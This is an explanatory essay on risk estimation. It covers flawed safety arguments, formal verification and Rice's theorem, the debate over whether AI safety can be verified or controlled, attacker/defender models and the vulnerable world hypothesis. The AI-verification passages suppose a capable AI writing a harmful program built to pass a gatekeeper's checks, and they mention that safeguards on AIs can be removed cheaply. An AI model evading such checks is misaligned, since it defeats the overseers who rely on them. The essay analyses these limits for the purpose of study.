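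The chance of a serious mistake in most scientific work is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released about two to four times the energy its designers had predicted, because their model left out an important reaction.

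One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. One group calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. The group's argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit the group had calculated for the risk.

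The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone around to ask the question would live on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found a simpler mistake. The same group had put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below two in a hundred million, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk just below that limit in every ten-year period would add up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. A second group of physicists withdrew similar reassurances after Kent criticised them. Kent also stresses that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. The physicists had shown only that a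 larger risk would have left visible traces, so the actual risk could be zero.

How alarming the formula is depends mostly on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, which is the number we know least about. A mistake in a safety argument usually doesn't mean the activity is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, they got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. In their main example, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues claim only that it would be overly bold to assign P(X | not A) a tiny value without a separate argument for it, not that the risk was high.

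One way to supply such an argument is to give several independent reasons for safety, each covering the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from them. Finally, it argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

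Even so, such reasoning cannot justify arbitrarily small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind that analysis has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is about 10⁻²⁴. That is still negligible, but it is ten million billion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

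### What a proof proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It avoids Dijkstra's problem because a proof can cover every possible input without trying any of them, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The team assumed that the hardware and the software that translated the code into machine instructions both worked correctly.

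Binary search shows how an assumption behind a proof can fail. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version in the 1980s with a proof that it was correct. Twenty years later the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that it contained a bug, which he had also copied into the standard library of the Java programming language. To find the middle, the program added two positions in the list and halved the result. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store and come out negative. The proof was valid for whole numbers of unlimited size, but computers often store numbers in formats that have a maximum.

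A program can also meet its specification and still kill people. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software responded to the sensor's readings as its designers intended. The fault was in the design, so a proof that the code matched it would not have prevented the crashes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating explicitly what a system is supposed to guarantee, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

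For AI, the specification is the hardest part. Engineers can state mathematically that a program never writes outside its own area of memory. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that an AI never harms people, partly because harm depends on facts about people and the world that aren't in the program.

Proofs can also contain mistakes. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that any checker of a proof also needs checking, as does the second checker, without end. More checking makes us more confident but never certain. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

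This endless series of checkers rules out absolute certainty about anything, including simple arithmetic, so it can't be a special reason to worry about AI. The practical concern is how often proved properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on this.

### Rice's theorem

Even without human error, no single method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. This follows from a theorem the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that the same limit applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't. The theorem covers only what a program does, so it doesn't rule out checking how a program is written, such as counting whether it has more than 100 lines.

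No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program would ever open a certain safe. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would open the safe if the checker classifies it as harmless and stop without opening the safe if the checker classifies it as dangerous, so the checker would be wrong either way.

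*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a less contrived example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if no such number exists, an old claim known as Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone with a checker that could certify every harmless program could settle this and many other mathematical problems by submitting programs to it.

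His results also show that safety is harder to confirm than danger. If a program is going to open the safe, we will find out by running it for long enough, but no amount of watching can prove that a program will never open it. He shows that any checker that never approves a dangerous program must fail to approve some harmless program about as long as the checker itself.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle we could run a program until it either opened the safe or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Setting a time limit helps, since we can then run the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program this way.

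### The case that nobody can assure AI safety

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses limits like these to argue that people can never fully control advanced AI. He writes that the best they can hope for is "safer AI", which isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake, because there is no such thing as partial safety from extinction. In a 2024 remark quoted in the forum post *designing for perpetual control*, he says that an AI that keeps rewriting itself and is guaranteed to stay safe would be like a perpetual motion machine.

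Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. But an impossibility result for the hardest case doesn't carry over to the easier ones, and he accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. His remark about partial safety also treats a probability as if it were an outcome. Humanity either goes extinct or it doesn't, but the difference between a 10% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance matters a great deal.

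Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems and conjectures about what AI, or the people trying to control it, cannot do. They conclude that the results about logical deduction, including Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. They are more cautious about the claim that AI is uncontrollable, which their table lists as shown only without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". They also warn that some of the theorems are too specific, or make too many hidden assumptions, to apply widely.

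Later papers make stronger claims. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five barriers to building safe AI. It claims, for example, that developers can't find a safe system, can't check whether they have one and can't teach safety from data. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AIs that rewrite themselves. Whether a safe system will stay safe after its next change is also a question about behaviour, so no method can answer it correctly for every system. If a second AI supervised the first, the same limit would apply to checking the second.

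Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and he calls such a system narrow rather than general. This conclusion depends partly on how he defines "general". An AI that could do any office job would be general in the ordinary sense even if its developers never let it change, and he accepts that developers can verify one fixed system at one moment. Developers could also reject every update that doesn't come with a proof of safety. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, although they would reject some safe updates.

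He also argues that checking even a single finite system can take impractically long in the worst case. This argument assumes that some problems a computer can solve with little memory still take a very long time, which almost all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's results don't depend on an unproved assumption like this.

### One program and all programs

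The main reply to the impossibility argument is that we can still verify a particular program even though no method works on all of them. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but it doesn't imply that there is a program on which every checker fails. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Engineers only need a method that works on the program they intend to use, and they can write that program so that it is easy to check.

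Pérez-Acle writes that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program she has to allow and none that she has to refuse. The list can leave out other harmless programs. The Linux operating system already works this way when it accepts small add-on programs into its core. It runs an add-on only if it can establish that the program is safe, so it rejects some that would have done no harm. Gumbau Mezquita reports a similar proposal for AI, made by Melo and colleagues in 2025, to build only systems that are certain to stop, so that checking them is possible in principle.

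The theorems also describe the worst case, which may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps caught every unsafe program among the shortest but missed 30% of those among the longest. Watching for 64 steps missed only two in the whole collection, and 128 steps missed none.

This is reassuring about accidents in simple programs, but much less so about AI. Training a neural network produces billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody fully understands, which makes it harder to check than code written line by line. A capable AI that wanted to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper would write it to pass the gatekeeper's checks rather than at random. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, every checker faster than running the program failed against a program written to defeat it.

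A more promising approach is to check what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. If an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a simple checker can verify the proof, even if the AI is untrustworthy and nobody understands how it works. This only helps with products that have a clear specification. It doesn't work for an AI that advises a president or runs a company, where the harm may come from what people do with its advice. So whether verification can make AI safe depends less on Rice's theorem than on how much useful work AIs can do to specifications that people know how to write.

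### How airliners became safe

Commercial aviation has reached very low failure rates without a guarantee that nothing will fail. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight worldwide between 2018 and 2022 had a 1 in 13.7 million chance of dying in an accident or attack. The figure includes both 737 MAX crashes. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,500 years on average before dying this way. Between 1968 and 1977 the risk was about 1 in 350,000, almost 40 times as high.

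Nobody showed in advance that airliners would be this safe. The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours doesn't count software faults, because regulators couldn't measure how rare those faults were. Regulators asked manufacturers to follow careful development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inadequate. They described the official position as requiring a very low failure rate, then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that a system had achieved it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because their results don't deserve confidence.

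The evidence came from use. Airlines make around 40 million flights a year, and if these last about two hours on average, the world's fleet flies a billion hours roughly every twelve years. That is far more experience than any manufacturer could get from testing, though it is spread over many designs. Investigators studied each crash, and manufacturers and airlines changed designs, training and procedures to make a repeat less likely. Manufacturers also kept most of each new aircraft close to designs that had flown safely for years.

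Safety engineers can make failure extremely rare without listing every failure mode or proving that none remain. But airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes that killed tens of thousands of people. They could keep learning this way because no single crash was large enough to end aviation.

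## Why an attacker needs only one gap

Fixing the fault behind a plane crash doesn't make the remaining faults more likely, but a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try a window instead. Average failure rates are therefore much less informative once somebody is trying to cause the failure. A program that fails on one input in 10²⁰ will almost never fail by accident, but anybody who knows that input can make it fail every time.

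### Attackers who respond to the defence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began to estimate terrorism risk with a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Experts estimate the probability of an attack, its chance of success and the damage it would do, then multiply the three figures. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that this method can go badly wrong because terrorists act on their own knowledge, which may include the experts' estimates.

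Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He rules out the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so neither of the attacks the experts ranked highest happens. A less confident attacker might trust the experts' judgment of what would succeed and choose the attack they ranked first, which would make their top prediction come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

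Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people at an undefended target. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each of the two. Since B is more likely to work, the defender might protect only B's target. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it wouldn't and switches to A, whose target is undefended. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

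On Brown and Cox's figures, being able to investigate both attacks makes the attacker more dangerous. Such an attacker strikes 72% of the time and succeeds whenever he does, while one who does no research always strikes but succeeds 60% of the time. Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because he may discover that neither would work and give up, but this is true only of the risk of an attempt, not of a successful attack.

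Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another invented example, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, but only 11% of 1,011 type B attacks did. A defender who saw only these totals would strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary ones carried out nearly all the type B attacks. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A: 91% against 50% for the elite, and 10% against 5% for the rest. Better defences against A could push both groups towards B and so raise the share of attacks that succeed. (The 91% comes from only eleven attacks, so a real analyst should be wary of it.)

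Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the full range of what the attacker might know, and making infrastructure better able to keep working after an attack. But hedging this way can save fewer lives. If the attacker in the two-target example does no research, defending both targets saves 480,000 lives, while defending B alone saves 540,000.

### A million bugs

The computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified the attacker's advantage in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy, an IRA member, wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs in its software before Paddy does. The software has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help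 from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs to stumble on, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. The chance of finding one *particular* bug within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/1,000,000,000)

Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in his first year, over 10 million hours of searching, but there is only about a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them.

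Anderson's paper instead has Brian finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, but these results don't follow from the paper's inputs. *Security Engineering*, a textbook Anderson published in the same year, has the same example with the right figures. In a second version there, Brian conscripts all of Britain's 50,000 computer science graduates, which gives him 100 million hours of testing a year. That would produce roughly the paper's results, so Anderson may have mixed up the two versions. The table compares them, assuming that Paddy finds ten bugs in ten years.

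| Brian's testing per year | Bugs he finds in the first year | Chance that he has found Paddy's first bug after one year | The same after ten years | Chance that he has found all ten of Paddy's bugs after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | about 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | about 1 in 16 billion |
| 100 million hours | about 95,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1% |

The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion that a part-time attacker can beat a huge defensive effort. To have a 90% chance of finding Paddy's first bug within a year, Brian would need 2.3 billion hours of testing, or more than a million full-time testers.

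This advantage comes from the number of bugs. If there were only one, Paddy would also need a billion hours on average to find it, and Brian, with 10,000 times as many hours, would almost certainly find it first. With a million bugs, Paddy finds one a million times faster on average, because any of them will do. Brian's chance of having found the one Paddy uses doesn't improve, unless he can search fast enough to find nearly all of them. Each extra bug adds to Paddy's chance of finding one because Anderson assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, whereas counting punctures more finely left the driver's risk unchanged.

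He considers three possible ways around this problem. First, perhaps few of the bugs matter for security. If only 1% do, Paddy needs about 100,000 hours to find one, so he has to recruit a hundred helpers or trade bugs with other groups. Even then, his task takes far less work than Brian's.

Second, one fix might remove a whole class of bugs. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than will fit there. A better compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, might prevent all of these. If every bug were a stack overflow, that one fix would remove all million. But if only half were, Paddy would need two years instead of one to find a bug.

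Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so drive away the developers the companies wanted to attract. The proof of seL4 eight years later showed that this was technically possible, at least for 8,700 lines of code, whereas Windows 2000, the product in Anderson's example, had about 35 million.

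Defenders may also choose not to fix the bugs they find. Anderson imagines the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff have found a way into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successful operations, but would probably never hear about foreign operations it failed to prevent.

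### Easy bugs, known bugs and races

Real bugs vary in how hard they are to find, so testing helps more than it does in Anderson's example. Brady, Anderson and Ball showed in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* that after long testing of a large system, the time needed to find the next bug grows at best in proportion to the total testing so far. If Brian doubles his testing, Paddy's search may take twice as long. In Anderson's example, where a million bugs are equally hard to find, doubling Brian's first 10 million hours would lengthen Paddy's search by only about 1%.

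But this assumes that Paddy looks in the same places as Brian. Brady and colleagues write that when one team hands over software it has tested, the next team often finds important bugs quite quickly, because each team concentrates on different parts or uses of the software. An attacker can look for the parts the defender has neglected.

In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson lists the assumptions behind this kind of model. There must be many bugs, they must be independent, testers must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it turns up. The last assumption is particularly unrealistic, since IBM typically fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson also notes that most network attacks at the time used published bugs for which a fix was already available, so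 many attackers could use known gaps that defenders had left open instead of finding new ones.

Bugs aren't always independent either. This helps the defender when one compiler can remove a whole class of them, but it can also help the attacker. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about twenty years, and few outsiders had paid attention to these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective.

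In *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010), Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch model the search for each security bug as a race between defenders and attackers, and the defenders have to win every race. They consider a program with 15 bugs and 500 attackers. If everyone is equally good at finding bugs, the defenders need a 99.3% chance of winning each race to have a 90% chance of winning all 15. That takes about 71,000 defenders, or 142 for every attacker.

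Härtig and colleagues get even higher numbers, and in some cases find that no number of defenders would be enough. They present this as a mathematical proof that perfect security is impossible outside unrealistic cases. But they assume that the two sides search in steps, which they suggest thinking of as days, and that the attackers win if both sides find a bug in the same step. These assumptions limit the defenders' chance of winning, and the limit rises towards 100% as the steps get shorter. Counting ties as losses does reflect a real problem, though, since a bug that the defenders find today can still do harm until users install the fix.

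The same reasoning applies to Paddy and Brian. If Brian fixed every bug the moment he found it, he would beat Paddy to all but about 1 in 10,000 of them. Out of a million bugs, Paddy would still find about a hundred before Brian did, at a rate of roughly one a year to begin with.

### Why a defender might give up

In Anderson's example both sides work a fixed number of hours, but real opponents decide how much effort to make. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a contest on several fronts in which the attacker needs to win only one and the defender has to hold them all. If there are many fronts, the defender can expect to gain nothing overall, even with an advantage on each front, and it will sometimes surrender without making any effort.

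Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, model a contest between an attacker and a defender over *n* fronts. Each side decides how much to spend on each front without seeing the other's choice, and its chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. The defender gets a prize worth *D* if it holds all *n* fronts, and the attacker gets a prize worth *A* if it wins at least one. Neither gets back what it spent. The paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own.

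If *D* is at least (*n* − 1) × *A*, the defender always fights, and its chance of holding every front is

(*D*/(*A* + *D*))ⁿ

If *D* is smaller than that, the defender fights with probability *D*/((*n* − 1) × *A*) and otherwise spends nothing.

Suppose there are four fronts, and winning is worth 200 tokens to the defender and 80 to the attacker. The defender then fights five times out of six. When it fights, it spends about 63 tokens for a 32% chance of winning 200, which is also worth about 63 tokens, so on average it does no better than if it surrendered. But it can't surrender every time, because the attacker would then spend almost nothing and the defender would gain by fighting.

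A government defending against a catastrophe therefore has little reason to surrender, because it has far more at stake than most attackers. Suppose there are 1,000 fronts and the defender's prize is worth 10,000 times the attacker's. The formula gives the defender about a 90% chance of holding every front, though it spends 10,000 times as much as the attacker.

The best way to attack depends on how spending affects the result. If a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the spending there, the attacker should spread its effort evenly over all the fronts, because extra spending on any one front brings diminishing gains. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies contests in which the side that spends more on a target always wins it. There the attacker should strike at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. The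 defender should spend random amounts on every target, or sometimes nothing on any of them. Both sides randomize because an opponent who could predict their spending would win by spending slightly more in the right place.

### Testing the theory in a laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender each divided tokens among four targets, described to them only as boxes. Half the students played by the "lottery" rule, in which a player's chance of winning a target was their share of the tokens on it. The other half played by the "auction" rule, in which the player with more tokens on a target won it. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 as attacker and 20 as defender. The defender's prize was always 200 tokens, while the attacker's was 40 in half the rounds and 80 in the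 other half.

In theory, attackers under the lottery rule should always have struck all four targets. Under the auction rule, they should have struck one random target 80% of the time when their prize was 40 and every time when it was 80. Defenders should always have covered all four targets when the attacker's prize was 40. When it was 80, they should have given up 17% of the time under the lottery rule and 37.5% under the auction rule.

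| Rule and attacker's prize | Attackers striking exactly one target | Attackers striking none | Defenders covering all four | Defenders covering none | Attacker's success rate (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 44% | 10% | 92% | 5% | 51% (52%) |
| Lottery, 80 | 46% | 5% | 84% | 12% | 68% (74%) |
| Auction, 40 | 61% | 28% | 87% | 6% | 33% (40%) |
| Auction, 80 | 70% | 11% | 62% | 30% | 68% (69%) |

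An earlier version of the paper, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), reported that attackers under the auction rule struck a single random target more than 80% of the time. The figures in the table reach that level only if we include attackers who struck nothing.

The defenders behaved much as the theory predicted, including in how often they gave up. The attackers did not under the lottery rule, where only 24% to 32% struck all four targets. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that players found it natural to concentrate on one target because one success was enough to win. This seems to have reduced their earnings, so an attacker who needs only one gap may still do better by trying several places. When players who spent far too much are excluded, attackers who struck one target for the smaller prize could expect to gain 3.8 tokens a round against a typical defender, compared with 6.7 for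 those who struck all four. For the larger prize, the figures were 23 and 29. The difference almost disappears when the overspenders are included.

Defenders did best under the auction rule when the attacker's prize was small. They spent about 98 tokens a round, compared with the attackers' 18, held all four targets two-thirds of the time and made an average profit of 36 tokens. The attackers lost tokens even though they needed only one success. When the attacker's prize was larger, defenders held all four targets only 32% of the time under either rule. They roughly broke even under the auction rule and lost 14 tokens a round under the lottery rule.

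### What the attacker's advantage depends on

The attacker benefits from many separate targets only if the loss of one brings down the whole system. Kovenock and Roberson also analyse sets of targets that back each other up, so that the attacker has to win every target in a set. This redundancy helps the defender for the same reason that spare parts make a machine more reliable.

For one gap to be enough, a single breach must also cause the whole loss. Under the lottery rule with the smaller prize, the defender can expect to hold each of the four targets five times out of six, but all four only 48% of the time. If each target were worth a quarter of the prize, the same spending would preserve 83% of the value on average. Brown and Cox similarly argue that whether terrorists hit a substation matters less than whether the attack causes a widespread blackout. A power grid that can route electricity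 around the damaged substation avoids the blackout, leaving only repairs.

None of these models includes a penalty for getting caught. The students who attacked risked only the tokens they spent, and Paddy can test software for years without risking arrest. In theory, an attacker under the lottery rule with the smaller prize earns a profit of about 8 tokens a round and fails 48% of the time. A fine of about 16 tokens for each failed attack would eliminate that profit if neither side changed its spending. Real attackers may also give themselves away before they reach their target. Punishment does little to deter somebody who expects to die in the attack, but it can deter the people whose help he needs.

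Finally, the models leave out recovery. Banks lose money to fraud every year and carry on, so they don't need to close every gap. In a survey of cash-machine fraud that Anderson describes, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, so they suffered much less fraud. The army can't recover from the theft of Paddy's list, because fixing the bug won't make the informers' names secret again.

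## How small risks add up over time and across people

Paddy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a bug in any given hour, but he eventually finds one because he keeps looking. Small risks of catastrophe can add up in the same way when a society runs the same risk year after year, or when many people each pose a small risk at the same time.

If the chance of a catastrophe in one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* such years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in that time, is therefore

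1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. Adding up the hundred yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice.

The formula also works for people who act independently. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is also 63%. None of them would seem dangerous, because the chance that a particular person had caused a catastrophe would pass 50% only after almost 700,000 years.

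Any yearly risk that stays the same forever, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. But at one in a billion a year, the cumulative risk would take about 700 million years to reach 50%. We therefore can't tell when to expect a catastrophe just from knowing that it is certain eventually, just as we can't tell when a security system will fail from the claim that every such system eventually does.

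### When the total stays small

Risks add up to much less if they shrink over time. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The first decade contributes about 10%, the second 5% and the third 2.5%. However long this continues, the contributions never total more than about 20%, and the exact cumulative risk over all time is 18%.

If the yearly risk falls towards zero too slowly, the chance of avoiding catastrophe still falls towards zero over time. For example, if the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on, it drops below 0.1% within a thousand years and keeps falling. But the chance of getting through *n* years is 99/(99 + *n*), which also falls towards zero.

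| Yearly risk | Cumulative risk over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102 … | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% for a decade, then halving every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |

There is some chance of never having a catastrophe if and only if all the yearly risks add up to a finite total and catastrophe isn't certain in any single year. Each year's risk here means the chance of a catastrophe in that year if none has happened before.

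### Risks that are connected

The formula with a single *p* assumes that the years, or the people, are independent. Suppose a new technology is either harmless or carries a 2% risk every year, and we think these two possibilities are equally likely. Taken on its own, any given year has a 1% risk. But the cumulative risk over a century is 43% instead of 63%, and it can never exceed 50%, because there is an even chance that the technology is harmless. If a century passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the technology is dangerous drops to 12% and the risk for the following year to 0.23%. (If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this reassurance faces the same objection as the argument about the particle collider, since only survivors are around to feel reassured.)

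Suppose a million people have access to the same weapon, which has an even chance of being a dud, and each has a two-in-a-million chance of using it this year. Each person's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million, but the chance that at least one of them causes one is 43%. As with the machine of 1,000 parts, if we know only each person's chance, the overall chance could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

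When risks have a common cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe is usually lower than the formula gives. That lower chance is not reassuring if the harm builds up from many separate attacks. If one attack inspires others, there may be more quiet years, but the bad years will be much worse.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom makes the best-known argument about dangers that spread to many people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and we can't put a drawn ball back.

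Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard might have persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, but physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. Even in the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

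If a billion people could each make a bomb that destroys a city, and one in a million of them used one each year, they would destroy about a thousand cities a year. None of them could destroy civilisation alone, since each would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities, so the danger comes from the number of people. Bostrom calls those who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks a small fraction of any large population will have a motive, such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

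The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to put the world in this position. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. But if they could make a disease that kills billions, he expects civilisation would be destroyed within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, though neither managed to cause a catastrophe.

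Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everybody opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

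Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He thinks much stronger policing and global governance could protect us, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that we are doomed. But no record of safe inventions could refute it, because the next invention might always be the black ball. The easy nukes example shows that such a technology is conceivable, but not how likely we are to find one, and physics happened to make the real bomb hard to build.

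In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that superhuman AI would make such discoveries much more likely and put them within reach of people who now lack the skill. He thinks it matters little whether any single AI refuses to help, because some groups will want AIs without such limits, and removing safeguards takes few resources. In terms of the formula, AI could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe without making any of them more inclined to do it.

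### A formula for the end of civilisation

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this worry into a formula with two inputs. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that could end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is

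(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

The median survival time, when the chance of having survived is down to 50%, is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's chance of starting a war that ends it could be no more than 1 in 2,900 per year.

Biotechnology could make *E* far larger. Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found about 1.5 million authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five of the papers. If a future discovery gave all 180,000 the means to end civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year, the median survival time would be about 39 years. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each person's annual chance would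 have to be below about 1 in 260 million.

Growth in *E* shortens these times. If *E* grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 195. Sotos also suggests that the model could explain why we see no other civilisations in space. After 80 times the median, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left, and 10²⁴ is roughly his figure for the number of stars in the visible universe.

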